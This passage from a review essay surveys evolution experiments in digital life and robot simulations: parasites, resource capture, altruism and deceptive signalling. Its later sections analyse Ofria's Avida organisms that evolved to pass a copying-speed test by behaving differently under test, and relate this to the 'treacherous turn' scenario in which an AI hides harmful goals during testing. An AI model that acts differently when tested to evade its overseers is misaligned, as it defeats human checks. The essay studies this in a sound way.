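- They exposed hosts to a fixed mix of parasites saved from the midpoint of an earlier run. The hosts became more complex than hosts without parasites, but less so than when the parasites could evolve in response.
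- They replayed the changing mix of parasites from an earlier run, so that the parasites varied over time without reacting to the new hosts. The result was again intermediate.
- They matched one host mutant against one parasite mutant at a time, which removed the diversity of a whole population. Hosts ended up no more complex than those that had evolved without parasites.

Mutations that replaced one function with another in a single step were also more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites. Seoane and Solé (2019), in *How Turing parasites expand the computational landscape of digital life*, found a similar push towards complexity in a much simpler model, to which they had also added the parasites themselves.

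In Avida, parasites survived to the end in 38 of the 50 runs, and no host population died out. In 11 of the other 12 runs, the parasites disappeared after the hosts evolved one of the two hardest functions. These results are good evidence that parasites, once present, can persist and change their hosts, but no evidence that replicators produce them, because the researchers wrote the infection mechanism, set the 80% share and added the first parasites by hand.

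### Parasites that nobody added

*Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism* (Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg, 2021) reports a series of experiments with Stringmol, which is a better test of whether parasites arise. Stringmol's programs are strings of symbols. Two strings bind if parts of their code match well enough, and the code of one or both then runs. A replicator copies whatever suitable string it has bound to, rather than itself, and that string may be identical to the replicator or quite different.

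A string P is a parasite on a replicator R if R copies P but P does not copy R. A string can be a parasite on one replicator but not another. The researchers tested for this by running each pair of strings in both orders with mutation switched off.

A string in Stringmol needs only a binding site to be copied, and longer strings take more time to copy. A mutant that has lost its copying code but can still bind therefore has an immediate advantage, because it is shorter and is copied faster. Earlier versions of Stringmol let any string meet any other, and parasites that were copied quickly soon drove those populations to extinction.

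In 2021 the researchers placed the strings on a grid of 12,500 cells, where each string could interact only with its immediate neighbours. They started each of 20 runs with 100 hand-written replicators. Short parasites arose almost at once. Twelve populations died out, while the other eight were still going after two million time steps.

The grid made survival possible because a parasite can use only the replicators next to it. In the surviving populations, replicators advanced into empty cells in waves, with parasites gathering along the trailing edge. A parasite that used up the replicators around it had nothing left to copy it, while replicators elsewhere kept spreading. Even so, more than half the populations died out.

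The surviving replicators evolved defences, one of which was to waste time. Before copying its partner, a replicator overwrote its own code with an identical copy. This delayed both replicators and parasites, so parasites gained less from being short. For example, if a replicator takes 60 steps to copy and a parasite takes 20, the parasite reproduces three times as fast. If both are delayed by 60 steps, the times become 120 and 80, and the parasite reproduces only 1.5 times as fast.

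In another defence, the replicator handed control to its partner during the interaction, and copying went ahead only if the partner's code handed control back. Identical replicators did so, but short parasites lacked the code for it. One such parasite occupied a replicator for 218 steps without being copied. Parasites that could pass the check soon appeared, and replicators then evolved further checks.

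The new parasites usually descended from replicators that had lost part of their code, not from older parasites. They often inherited the instructions that the check required. In the run that the researchers examined most closely, only 323 of 5,671 interactions were parasitic at 1.5 million steps. With so few parasites, the defences generally did replicators more harm than good, so replicators lost them and parasites returned.

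### Stealing that mostly failed to spread

In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) gave programs a way to steal, but stealing remained uncommon in most of their experiments. This seems to be evidence against the idea that parasites follow once programs can copy themselves.

Their soup contains 16,384 random Z80 programs of 32 bytes, which interact in pairs as in the soup with polynomial tasks. But both programs in a pair run at once, each with its own processor, and running instructions takes energy. Each program receives 24 units of energy per epoch, can store up to 255 and uses one unit per instruction. The chance that a program runs the next instruction equals its share of the pair's energy, so programs with more energy run faster.

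An added instruction, STEAL, removes energy from the partner. The thief normally receives 80% of it and the rest disappears. A hand-written copier needs only 11 instructions, so it spends 11 units on a copy. If it steals 16 units once, its energy changes over an encounter as follows:

| | Partner does not steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Program does not steal | +13 | −3 |
| Program steals | +25.8 | +9.8 |

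This is a prisoner's dilemma. A program gets more energy by stealing, whatever its partner does, but two programs that steal from each other end up with less than two that don't. In standard models where partners meet at random and have no memory, stealing would be expected to win.

Self-copying programs arose from the random bytes, and stealing settled at a low level even when the computer paired programs at random. Mutations might have kept stealing rare by breaking the thieves' code, so Jha and colleagues also ran tests without mutation. They seeded 1% of a random soup with working copiers and, separately, 1% with the STEAL instruction. Thieves still remained below 20% of the population.

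The researchers' main explanation is that thieves destroy energy they need for copying. With only the basic allowance to draw on, a thief's pair runs out before the copy is complete if

2ε < L(1 + (1 − α)δ)

where ε is the energy each program receives, *L* is the number of instructions needed for a copy, α is the share of stolen energy that the thief keeps and δ is the average amount it takes per instruction. With the values above, the limit is about 17 units. In the tests without mutation, thieves did do much worse at 32 units than at 16.

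Further experiments fit this explanation less well. The team made STEAL easier to evolve and tried 24 combinations of α and δ, with ten runs of each. Averaged over the four values of α, the results were:

| Energy taken per theft (δ) | Thieves in the population |
|---|---|
| 4 | 11% |
| 8 | 17% |
| 16 | 31% |
| 24 | 8% |
| 32 | 23% |
| 64 | 30% |

Stealing remained a minority behavior but did not disappear. Thieves did not become steadily rarer as thefts grew larger, and making theft more efficient did not consistently help them. This may be partly because programs that have saved energy can exceed the limit.

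A simpler model suggests that timing also matters. It contains 1,000 agents, each of which always cooperates or always defects. In each pair, the agent with more energy is more likely to overwrite the other's strategy. If the winner is chosen after the pair interacts, defectors take over because they have just gained energy from their victims. If the winner is chosen beforehand, that gain comes too late to affect the encounter, and cooperators take over. When the timing rule can also evolve, cooperators win as long as mutual defection does not increase the pair's total energy. Even when it does, cooperators keep a substantial share of the population.

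The layout of the population had a larger effect once some places received more energy than others. Populations in which programs were paired at random stayed simple and low in energy, while programs that met only their neighbours evolved more complex copiers and kept more energy.

Programs also solved arithmetic tasks together when energy was scarce. If both solved a joint task, each received six times the basic allowance, and if both solved a task alone, each received five times. If only one worked alone, it received seven times the allowance and the other received twice the allowance. Most populations came to favour the joint task, particularly when programs met only their neighbours. Programs solved the joint task far less often when they had to evolve their own way of sharing the numbers they needed.

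In these experiments, a program counts as "cooperative" if it doesn't steal energy while copying itself, even though it still reproduces by overwriting its partner. In one recorded encounter, a thief drained energy from its partner twice. The partner, which did not steal, overwrote the STEAL instructions and then began copying itself over the thief. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that non-stealing programs are not harmless in general. The energy they leave benefits whichever program occupies that memory next, often a copy of the program that left it.

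Exploitation also returned under other rules. In one version, the researchers took the energy for each operation from the program whose memory was in use, even if its partner was running the code. Even with STEAL disabled, programs evolved to work from the partner's half, so that copying used the partner's energy. The researchers call this strategy mutualistic because the programs depended on each other, but it does make one program supply the energy for another's copying. In another version, the program with more energy always ran first, and programs could also share energy. With thefts fixed at 16 units, stealing spread through a large part of the population.

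### How reliably parasites follow

The clearest count comes from Stringmol, where parasites appeared in all 20 runs and caused extinction in 12 of them. At 95% confidence, the true rate at which parasites appear under those conditions is at least about 86%. Tierra has no comparable count, and Avida's 50 runs measure how long parasites last after experimenters add them.

Parasites evolved in both Tierra and Stringmol. Because the two systems work quite differently, this is some evidence that parasites tend to follow once programs can copy themselves. A Tierran program copies itself, and its parasites run a neighbour's code, whereas a Stringmol replicator copies its partner, and its parasites get copied without copying others. Hickinbotham and colleagues also point to a non-digital case, laboratory experiments with RNA, the molecule that may have carried the first genes. In those experiments,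 parasites appeared early, and new ones later arose from mutated replicators. There is much less evidence for cheating among cooperators, since the only example here comes from Tierra.

Neither Tierra nor Stringmol started with a parasite, but their designers let programs use each other's copying machinery. In Tierra any nearby program can run it, and in Stringmol it initially works on almost anything that binds to it. Shorter programs also reproduced faster in the experiments where parasites flourished. Under these conditions, losing the copying code is an easy mutation that gives a program an immediate advantage, so parasites can be expected in nearly every run. The PNAS claim holds up well for parasitism in such environments, but it is too strong for replicators in general. In a system like Avida, where programs can't use each other's code, the same mutation leaves a program with no descendants.

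## Do evolved programs seize resources?

Copying uses up resources, so selection for programs that leave more copies should also favour those that are good at getting resources. According to some arguments about AI, agents with goals will also seek resources, since resources help with almost any goal. But "seizing resources" can mean three things. A program may use resources efficiently, making more copies from the same amount. It may take resources from others, as some parasites do. Or it may accumulate more than it needs now. Evidence that evolution produces one of these behaviours is not evidence for the other two.

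### Processor time in Tierra

Ray thought of processor time as the energy of digital life and memory as its living space. In Tierra, he could make the number of steps in a program's turn proportional to the program's size raised to a power he chose, as he explains in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*.

Suppose that copying takes ten steps per instruction. A program of 40 instructions then needs 400 steps to copy itself, and a program of 80 needs 800. If the shorter program always gets 40 steps per turn, it always needs ten turns. The longer program's speed depends on the power:

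| Power | Steps per turn for the 80-instruction program | Turns it needs per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 14.1 |
| 1 | 80 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 113 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 160 | 5 |

The longer program has twice as much to copy. If the power *p* in Ray's rule is below one, its turns are less than twice as long, so it copies itself more slowly than the short program. If *p* is one, its turns are twice as long, and the two programs copy themselves at the same rate. If *p* is above one, its turns are more than twice as long, and it copies itself faster. The number of turns per copy is proportional to size raised to the power of 1 − *p*.

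When the rule favoured small programs, Tierra's programs shrank. Ray repeated the run with different random numbers, and each time the programs eventually stopped shrinking. The smallest had 22 instructions, while other runs stopped at 27 or 30, apparently because no small change improved those programs. The 22-instruction program made its first copy in 146 steps, compared with 839 for the 80-instruction ancestor, so it was 5.75 times as fast. Its shorter length accounts for a factor of about 3.6, and the rest came from code that needed fewer steps to copy each instruction.

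Under rules that favoured large programs, the programs grew, usually levelling off in the upper hundreds of instructions. With a power of one, program lengths stayed in the eighties for between 178 million and 1.44 billion steps, then jumped to between 400 and 800 within one or two million steps. Self-copying programs therefore do not always shrink, and the shrinking was a response to Ray's rule.

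Faster copying seems to evolve very reliably. It evolved in repeated runs of Tierra, and more compact copiers also came to dominate the Z80 soup, a quite different system. The experimenters supplied little beyond a limited space in which faster copiers leave more descendants.

### A program that claimed twice its size

Ray found a 36-instruction Tierran program at the end of a run of fifteen billion steps. It copied three instructions on each pass through its copying loop, where the ancestor copied one. This saved much of the work of checking whether the copy was complete and jumping back to the start of the loop.

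The program also doubled its measured length before reserving memory for its offspring, so each offspring had 72 instructions' worth of memory and left half of it unused. In that run, the length of a program's turn equaled the size of its memory block, so the unused half doubled its processor time.

The trick made copying less efficient. The copying code counts down from the program's length to determine when to stop, and with the length doubled it had to count down twice for every instruction copied. That added three steps to each pass, for a total of 18. Copying each instruction took six steps instead of five, but the program was given twice as many steps to run.

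This is a clear case of programs taking a larger share, because the extra time came from a pool that all the programs used. The extra memory helped the programs immediately, so it was not a reserve for later. This is a single example, and it depended on a rule that measured how much memory a program held instead of how much code it contained.

### Earning processor time in Avida

According to *Digital Evolution* (O'Neill, 2003), Adami considers rewards for computations the most important difference between Avida and Tierra. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) describes the best-known experiment with these rewards. The ancestral program was 50 instructions long and could copy itself but could not perform any logic functions. Performing any of nine logic functions multiplied an organism's processor time, by amounts ranging from 2 for the two simplest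 functions to 32 for EQU, which marks the positions where two 32-bit strings match.

Since the rewards multiply each other, an organism that performs all nine functions earns 2²⁵, or about 34 million, times as much processor time as one of the same length that performs none. But these are relative shares, because the average organism always executes 30 instructions per update. If a population has just two organisms of the same length, each executing 30, and one of them evolves EQU, it gets 32 of every 33 instructions. It then executes about 58 per update, and the other executes about two. An organism that earns the EQU reward therefore slows the others down, even though the reward itself never runs out.

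Lenski and colleagues ran 50 populations of 3,600 organisms for 100,000 updates each, and EQU evolved in 23 of them. They then tried 36 environments in which one or two of the simpler functions were not rewarded, with ten populations in each. EQU evolved in 124 of these 360 populations, and at least once in every environment, so no particular simpler function was essential. But when only EQU was rewarded, it evolved in none of 50 populations, even though they produced more variants on average (about 21 million, compared with 12 million in the first experiment).

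At 95% confidence, none in 50 means a true rate below about 6%. A 32-fold increase in processor time was available throughout, but selection can only favour variants that already do better, so it cannot work towards a distant reward. In one population that did evolve EQU, the decisive mutation followed one that had destroyed a simpler function and cut the organism's fitness by more than half. EQU depended on that damage, and the lineage was lucky to evolve it, because only two organisms ever carried the damaged version without EQU.

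These results are good evidence that selection can build elaborate ways of obtaining a resource, but the experimenters supplied both the rewards and the steps leading to the largest one. An organism could also earn each reward only once in its life, so the experiment could not show whether evolution favours gathering resources without limit.

### Specialists

In that experiment, the reward for a function was the same however many organisms performed it. In *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms*, Chow, Wilke and colleagues (2004) made the reward for each of nine functions depend on a separate resource, which flowed in at a constant rate and was depleted as organisms used it. They varied the inflow rate over six orders of magnitude, with 3,000 organisms per population and 25 runs at each rate.

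When organisms deplete the resources they use, rare types have an advantage. If 900 organisms share one resource and 100 share another with the same inflow, each of the 100 gets nine times as much as each of the 900. At intermediate inflows, populations split into as many as six coexisting species, each using more of at least one resource than any other species. In one six-species community, one species used a single resource and another used five. All six could re-establish themselves from small numbers.

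When resources were very scarce, the extra functions used more energy than they provided, and organisms lived on the basic energy they all received. When resources were extremely plentiful, one fast-growing species took over. It performed only the simplest functions, because these provided enough energy for the whole population, and left the resources for the harder functions unused. So even when nothing competed for a resource, organisms did not evolve to collect it if they could copy themselves faster without it.

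### Food that grows back

A population can overuse its food when what it eats today affects what grows tomorrow. Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023) studied this in *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, using agents controlled by small neural networks. The agents move around a grid of 80,000 cells and eat plants, which regrow mainly next to other plants, so a patch eaten bare hardly recovers. An agent that keeps its energy high enough for 140 steps produces a mutated copy of itself in the same place. No score decides which agents reproduce, and the researchers never reset the world.

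The system collapsed in three of the five runs. In a fourth, agents ate all the patches on the map and lived mostly by travelling and eating isolated plants that sprang up at random. In the fifth, the population also used up most of the food at first, but later some agents travelled and ate whatever they found, while others stayed beside a patch, ate occasionally and let it spread.

The researchers tested 50 agents from the end of the fifth run, each one alone. Nine of them ate less readily when food was plentiful than when it was scarce. When the tested agents could reproduce and so face competitors, the group ate more, though after a while it slowed down again. Restraint makes sense if an agent or its offspring will still be there when the patch has grown, but less sense if an unrelated agent is about to eat the food.

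One run in five is very weak evidence about how often restraint evolves, because the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 72%. The result also depended on the design, as Hamon and colleagues had to tune the settings to get a stable world. They contrast their result with *The Hunger Games* (2015), a similar simulation with simpler agents and reproduction based on a fitness score, in which a single strategy took over. Overuse can also be temporary. In *Ideal Free Distribution in Agents with Evolved Neural Architectures* (2011), agents crowded onto one of two food patches and overused it midway through evolution, but later spread out in proportion to the food.

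### Killing and feeding

In several simulations, agents can take resources from each other by force. Fortuna and colleagues describe how prey in Avida evolve into predators when a mutation gives them an attack instruction. Executing it kills a neighbour and gives the predator resources in proportion to what the victim had accumulated.

*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* by Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) describes a much larger experiment. Its populations exceed 60,000 agents, each with its own neural network and no reward or score. Agents need water, energy and biomass, and they must collect extra biomass to reproduce. One attack kills every agent in the three-by-three square in front of the attacker. The victims' resources drop to the ground, where the attacker can eat them.

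Agents evolved to prey on each other and to travel far inland for resources. Agents that could see their surroundings became better at foraging and attacking than those that could not. Some behaviours appeared only when the world and the population were large enough, and they were more consistent at larger scales. A simulation may therefore show no predation simply because it is too small.

These systems gave programs a way to attack, so evolution only had to find when attacking was beneficial. Together with Tierra's hyper-parasites, which took over the processors of parasites, they suggest that programs in quite different kinds of system will take from others if the rules offer an easy way to do it. They are weaker evidence of how often programs would find a way that nobody had provided. Even when programs can steal, stealing need not become common, as shown by the Z80 programs that could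 take energy from their partners.

Selection can favour giving resources away as well. In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024) let agents hand one plant's worth of energy to a neighbour. Feeding another agent never helps the giver to survive or reproduce. According to Hamilton's rule, a standard result in evolutionary biology, such behaviour should still spread if

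*rb* > *c*

where *r* is how closely the two are related, *b* is the benefit to the receiver and *c* is the cost to the giver. An offspring here is an almost exact copy of its parent, so *r* is close to 1, and feeding should spread if the offspring gains more than the parent loses.

The researchers made life harder for infants in three ways, for example by reducing the energy they got from food, with 20 runs per setting. The more being fed lengthened an infant's life, the more feeding evolved, and the more agents directed it at their own offspring. This benefit explained only about a quarter of the variation in the amount of feeding (on a logarithmic scale), and the relationship was weaker when offspring were born at random places instead of next to their parents. The feeding action was built in, as attacking was in the other experiments. In both cases, selection favours whatever leads to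 more copies of the program, and holding more resources only sometimes does.

### Storing more than is needed now

Evidence of hoarding is rare, mostly because few experiments allow it. A Tierran program cannot save processor time for later or own memory beyond its block and its offspring's. Hamon's agents can store only three units of energy, which they use up in 120 steps. Bejjani's agents have a stomach of limited size.

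Even where agents can store more energy, they often do better by using it. In the feeding experiment, an agent can hold up to 200 units of energy and can reproduce whenever it has at least 85, which uses 30. An agent with a full store could produce four offspring in quick succession. Unless a shortage is coming, a lineage that saves energy will usually lose to one that spends it on reproduction.

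In *Evolution of an Adaptive Sleep Response in Digital Organisms*, Beckmann, McKinley and Ofria (2007) gave Avida's organisms an energy store and made the resource available for only part of each day, which shrank over the course of the run. They also added sleep instructions, which use a hundredth of the normal energy. In 37 of 50 runs, organisms evolved to sleep while the resource was unavailable. In one population, they went to sleep shortly before the resource disappeared and began preparing their calculations shortly before it came back.

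This is the closest that these experiments come to saving for the future. The organisms used less in bad times, but nothing indicates that they built up larger stocks of energy in good times. Such hoarding would be hard to detect anyway, because organisms with more stored energy also ran faster, so a large stock helped them even if no shortage followed.

Agents did accumulate far more than they needed in *Online Learning of Temporal Dependencies for the Sustainable Foraging Problem*, by Payne, Aishwaryaprajna and Lewis (2024). Each agent needs 2 units of food per step and can gather up to 5. The food starts at 500 units per agent and grows by 0.5% per step, so about 2.5 units grow back per step at first. An agent that takes only what it needs can continue indefinitely, but one that always takes 5 uses up the food in roughly 140 steps. By then it has stored about 500 units, which keep it alive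 for about 260 more steps.

Each agent carried 30 small neural networks that underwent selection during its lifetime. In 30 runs with groups of ten, the agents quickly learned to gather all the time, exhausted the food and died. With a form of memory, single agents often learned restraint, but groups lasted to the end in only 14% of runs. However, the researchers scored each network by the logarithm of the agent's energy store, which directly rewarded accumulation. The experiment therefore cannot show that hoarding arises without such a reward.

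A proper test of hoarding would need a store without a tight limit, shortages that a large stock could help a program survive, and no immediate benefit from holding that stock. None of these experiments meets all three conditions, so whether self-copying programs would evolve to hoard remains largely untested.

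## Does selection produce deception?

Functional deception is behaviour that selection favours because it misleads another agent or a test. A harmless fly that looks like a wasp benefits if birds leave it alone, even though the fly does not know what a wasp is.

Three conditions must hold for such behaviour to spread. First, someone has to respond to the signal or the test result, because a signal that nobody acts on can't mislead. Second, the two sides' interests have to conflict. If both do better when the receiver is well informed, selection favours accurate signals. Third, the sender has to gain more from the receiver's mistake than it loses by sending the signal. Researchers have varied the first two conditions in experiments with digital predators and simulated robots.

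### Mimics in Avida

Lehmann, Goldman and colleagues (2014), in *From Cues to Signals*, let predators and prey evolve together in Avida. Organisms needed ten units of food to reproduce, and a predator obtained a quarter of the food its victim had gathered. Half of all newborn prey were poisonous and a quarter were harmless. The remaining quarter were also harmless, but a mutation could give them an instruction that made them look like another class. A predator that ate poisonous prey lost some of its stored food. The researchers varied this loss from 1% to 100%, with 30 populations at each of nine levels.

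When the loss was above 20%, predators almost always evolved to avoid prey that looked poisonous. The potential mimics changed their appearance in every population, but they showed a clear preference for looking poisonous only at losses of 30% and 40%, not at 10% or 20%. The same instruction was available to them in all these populations, so the difference depended on whether predators responded to what it displayed.

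The researchers supplied the disguise, and selection only determined which appearance the programs displayed. The experiment is therefore good evidence about when selection favors deception, but not about whether programs would evolve a disguise without being given one.

### Robots around a food source

*Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007) varied the conflict of interest instead. Simulated robots moved around a square arena three metres wide that contained food and poison. Both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range, by the colour of the paper underneath. It gained a point for every twentieth of a second it spent on the food's paper and lost a point for every twentieth of a second on the poison's.

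Each robot could also emit blue light, without penalty, and see the blue light from others. A robot that lit up near food could help others find the food. But only eight of the ten robots in a colony could feed at once, and they sometimes pushed each other away, so attracting other robots was a disadvantage.

A small neural network controlled each robot. It connected ten inputs directly to three outputs, two for steering and one for the light. Evolution set the strengths of the 30 connections, starting from random values. The researchers later loaded evolved networks into real robots, which behaved like the simulated ones.

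The experiment had four versions. The ten robots in a colony were either genetically identical or unrelated. The computer bred the next generation either from the 20% of robots with the highest individual scores or from all the robots in the best 20% of colonies. Each version had 20 populations of 100 colonies, which evolved for 500 generations. For comparison, the researchers ran the same four versions with the blue lights disabled.

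| Robots in a colony | Selection between | Where robots lit up | Effect of the lights on feeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Colonies | Near food (12 populations) or near poison (8) | Better |
| Identical | Individuals | Near food or near poison | Better |
| Unrelated | Colonies | Near food or near poison | Better |
| Unrelated | Individuals | Away from food (all 20 populations) | Worse |

Lighting up near poison is also useful if other robots avoid the light, and in most of those populations they did. Signals were helpful in the three versions where robots had little to gain from misleading each other. A robot with identical colony-mates would only be misleading copies of itself. When the computer selected whole colonies, unrelated robots succeeded or failed together, so they gained nothing by beating a neighbour to the food. Only unrelated robots with individual scores benefited from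 keeping others away from the food, and their signals became deceptive.

In 17 of the 20 populations, robots in that version still tended to approach the light, even though they should have evolved to ignore or avoid it. Floreano and colleagues measured this by putting each robot half a metre from a stationary one with its light on and checking whether it had moved closer after ten time steps.

The likely explanation starts with the early generations, when robots lit up at random. As they got better at finding food and staying there, more blue light appeared around it, so approaching the light helped robots find food. Once robots had evolved to approach it, a robot could reduce the competition by lighting up somewhere else. In a separate experiment where robots had to emit light at random, they did evolve to approach it. The attraction also weakened over the last 200 generations of the main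 experiment, as one would expect if the light had become a poor guide to food.

### From clones to strangers

In *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller tested five levels of relatedness, from unrelated (0) through intermediate levels to identical (1), with 30 populations at each. The robots lived in groups of eight, of which six could feed at once, and selection always acted on individuals. The more closely related the robots were, the more reliably the light indicated the food's location (a correlation of 0.58) and the better they fed (0.64).

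When the researchers made robots blind to blue light, relatedness no longer had a significant effect on feeding, which is good evidence that the signals caused the difference. Unrelated robots that could see the light also fed less well than those that could not, so seeing it harmed them on average.

The total amount of signalling was a poor measure of how reliable the signals were. It did not correlate significantly with relatedness, because related robots lit up more near food and less elsewhere. Penalizing robots for using their lights did not change the main result.

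### Why robots kept giving information away

A robot can also keep others from the food by leaving its light off when it finds some. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, tracked how this behavior evolved, generation by generation, in 20 separate populations. They again used groups of ten unrelated robots and selected robots individually.

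To measure how much the light revealed, they divided each robot's view into four quarters and ranked these by the amount of blue light in them. They then recorded how often the food lay in the brightest quarter, the next brightest and so on. If these shares are *p*₁ to *p*₄, the information in the light is

I = (ln 4 − H) / ln 4, where H = −Σ *p* ln *p*

*I* is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in any quarter, because the light then gives no information about its location, and 1 if the food is always in the brightest quarter. The average *I* rose to 0.12 by generation 16, which is the value it would have if, for example, the food were in the brightest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the others 16% of the time.

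The amount of information then fell sharply until about generation 46. Robots lit up less in general, especially near food. By generation 52 they were less likely to light up near food than near poison. But the information never fell to zero, and robots remained slightly attracted to blue light until the end.

Concealment stopped improving because its success weakened the selection for it. When light indicates where food is, robots evolve to follow it, and a robot that lights up at the food soon has to compete for its place. As robots light up less near food, following the light becomes less useful, and robots evolve to be less attracted to it. A robot that lights up at the food then loses little, because few others come. Eventually, selection against lighting up is only just strong enough to offset new mutations that switch the light back on.

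The measurements support this account, though not strongly. Selection against lighting up near food was stronger when robots were more attracted to the light, but the average correlation was only 0.13, and it was significant in 11 of the 20 populations. The researchers also reduced the mutation rate a hundredfold from generation 250 onwards. Robots then lit up near food a third less often, as the account predicts. The light was still about as informative, because with fewer harmful mutations more robots found the food, which made up for each one lighting up less often.

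Weak selection also allowed wide variation in behavior. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time. About a third avoided blue light.

The 2009 paper describes this behaviour as suppressing information, whereas the 2007 paper calls a similar outcome deceptive. Some of the behaviour is probably just concealment. There is also a limit to how misleading the light could become, because a light that always pointed away from the food would be as informative as one that always pointed towards it, and robots could evolve to go the other way. False signals work only while receivers still do well enough by responding to them, or have not yet evolved to stop.

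### The organisms that stopped copying during a test

In the robot experiments, robots misled each other. Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, described a case in which digital organisms produced misleading results on the experimenter's test. Lehman and colleagues include his account in their collection of anecdotes.

Ofria was studying how organisms evolve when mutations are very frequent. Under those conditions, organisms can benefit from becoming more robust to mutations, but they can also benefit from performing tasks that speed up their copying. Ofria wanted to study robustness by itself, so he tried to prevent any increase in copying speed:

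1. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused.
2. It ran the mutant in an isolated test environment and measured how fast it copied itself.
3. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Otherwise the mutant stayed in the population.

The copying speed stayed constant for a while, as Ofria had intended, and then began to rise. He eventually found that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those numbers. They passed the test because they appeared not to reproduce at all, and then they copied themselves at full speed in the population.

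The rules of the experiment suggest how this could evolve. Suppose a mutation makes an organism halt when it receives the test's numbers. The mutant passes the test, and since it rarely receives those numbers elsewhere, it does about as well as its parent in the population. When one of its descendants acquires a mutation for faster copying, the test cannot detect the improvement. In a lineage without the halting code, the test would detect the same improvement and delete it. The halting code then spreads as a correlated trait, along with the faster copying it protects.

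Ofria next gave the test environment random inputs, drawn in the same way as those in the population. The organisms could no longer distinguish the test environment from their normal one. This helped, but copying speeds still went up. Organisms now used the randomness of the inputs so that they only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test.

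A hypothetical example shows why this was worthwhile. Suppose a task halves the time needed to make a copy. The parent never performs it, and a mutant performs it in a random half of its copying cycles. Out of 100 such mutants, about 50 happen to perform the task during the test, and the system deletes them. The other 50 take three-quarters of the normal time per copy on average, because half of their copies take half as long. They can therefore double in number about four times while the parent's type doubles three times. In that time, 100 organisms of the parent's type would grow to 800, and so would the 50 survivors, which would then pull ahead.

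This works because the system tests only mutants. Once an organism passes, it can leave any number of exact copies that are never tested, though its mutated descendants still are.

Repeating the test would slow the increase and favour organisms that perform the task more rarely. If the system tested each mutant ten times, only about one in a thousand of those that perform the task half the time would pass. But a mutant that performed it in a tenth of its cycles would pass all ten tests about 35% of the time. It would gain only about 5% in copying time, but even a small advantage can spread.

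Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage in the living population instead of relying on a separate test. The system removed any organism that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors. An organism could no longer benefit from behaving differently when tested, because the system now measured the same copying that would have given it an advantage.

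This remedy requires the ability to observe every organism constantly and remove any of them immediately. It also reacts only after an organism has replicated quickly in the population. That did no harm in Avida, where a fast copier could be deleted before its descendants took over, but the method would work poorly for behaviour that did serious damage the first time it occurred.

### What selecting on a test does

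If Ofria had measured the mutants without deleting any, selection would not have favored a different response to the test. Faster copiers would have spread, and the test would have detected them. Deleting the organisms that tested fast gave an advantage to any that were fast elsewhere but slow in the test. The more consistently the system removed the fast copiers it could detect, the larger the share of the remaining fast copiers it could not detect. Early in the experiment, passing the test was therefore good evidence that an organism copied slowly, but it became much weaker evidence later.

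A difference between test and normal behaviour is not always misleading. The Z80 programs that skipped their copying code during validation, for example, only saved running time, but in Ofria's case the difference hid what the test was meant to measure.

The robots' scores had another kind of weakness. They accurately measured how long each robot spent at the food, and the robots found no way to fake them, but when the computer selected individuals, a robot could do well by making its neighbours do badly. When the computer instead averaged the scores over each colony and selected whole colonies, selection favoured helpful signals. Anyone selecting on results therefore has to consider how one candidate can affect another's result, even if the measurement is accurate.

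### Deception without a deceiver

The robots provide unusually clear evidence that deception doesn't require intention. Their networks had no intermediate layer, and their only memory was a trace of recent contact with food or poison that faded within seconds. Whether a robot lit up depended on a weighted sum of ten numbers from its sensors. Evolution could keep it dark at the food just by making the connection from the food sensor to the light negative enough. Nothing in the network could represent what another robot would conclude from the light.

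*After 150 years of watching*, an article about the study of animal behaviour, sensibly concludes from these experiments that deception alone is not enough to show that an animal has a complex mind, since quite simple systems can evolve it. Better evidence would be the complexity of the deception, or whether the animal can deceive in many different contexts.

Ofria's organisms are easier to misread. He described their behaviour to the magazine Discover (2005) as "Let's play dead". But an organism needs no concept of a test to stop copying itself when it receives certain numbers, only code that runs differently on them. When Ofria made the inputs random, the old trick stopped working, and mutants that passed the test in a new way spread through the population. There is no sign that any single organism noticed the change and looked for another way to pass.

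Muehlhauser (2021), in *Treacherous turns in the wild*, nevertheless saw the case as an early example of a danger that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2014. In Bostrom's scenario, an AI with harmful goals realises that it will be released only if it behaves well during testing, so it cooperates until people can no longer stop it. Under Muehlhauser's behavioural definition, a system makes a "treacherous turn" if it learns to detect a test, hides undesired properties during it and shows them afterwards.

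When Xu (2021) linked to the essay on the forum LessWrong under the same title, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objected in the comments that a treacherous turn implies some planning and a model of the people in charge, both of which Avida's organisms lacked. He also considered the outcome unsurprising, since suppressing the failures a test catches adds selection for whatever the test misses. He thought a real treacherous turn would come without this kind of warning. Neel Nanda disagreed and argued that failed attempts by simpler systems were the kind of warning to expect.

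The case fits Muehlhauser's definition if a population can count as the thing that learns, which makes it relevant to anyone who repeatedly discards whatever fails a test. It isn't evidence that selection produces a system that understands it is being tested and plans accordingly. Whether trained AI models do this has to be tested on those models. In Bostrom's scenario, the AI could work out in advance that it should behave well, whereas Ofria's organisms evolved that behaviour as the system deleted many mutants, and those deletions might have warned an attentive experimenter.

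### How reliably deception evolves

The robot experiments provide the best quantitative evidence. In the 2007 experiment, unrelated robots selected on their individual scores evolved to light up away from the food in all 20 populations. In the later experiment, the signals of such robots were unreliable in all 30 populations, which suggests that at least about 90% of populations would evolve unreliable signals under those conditions.

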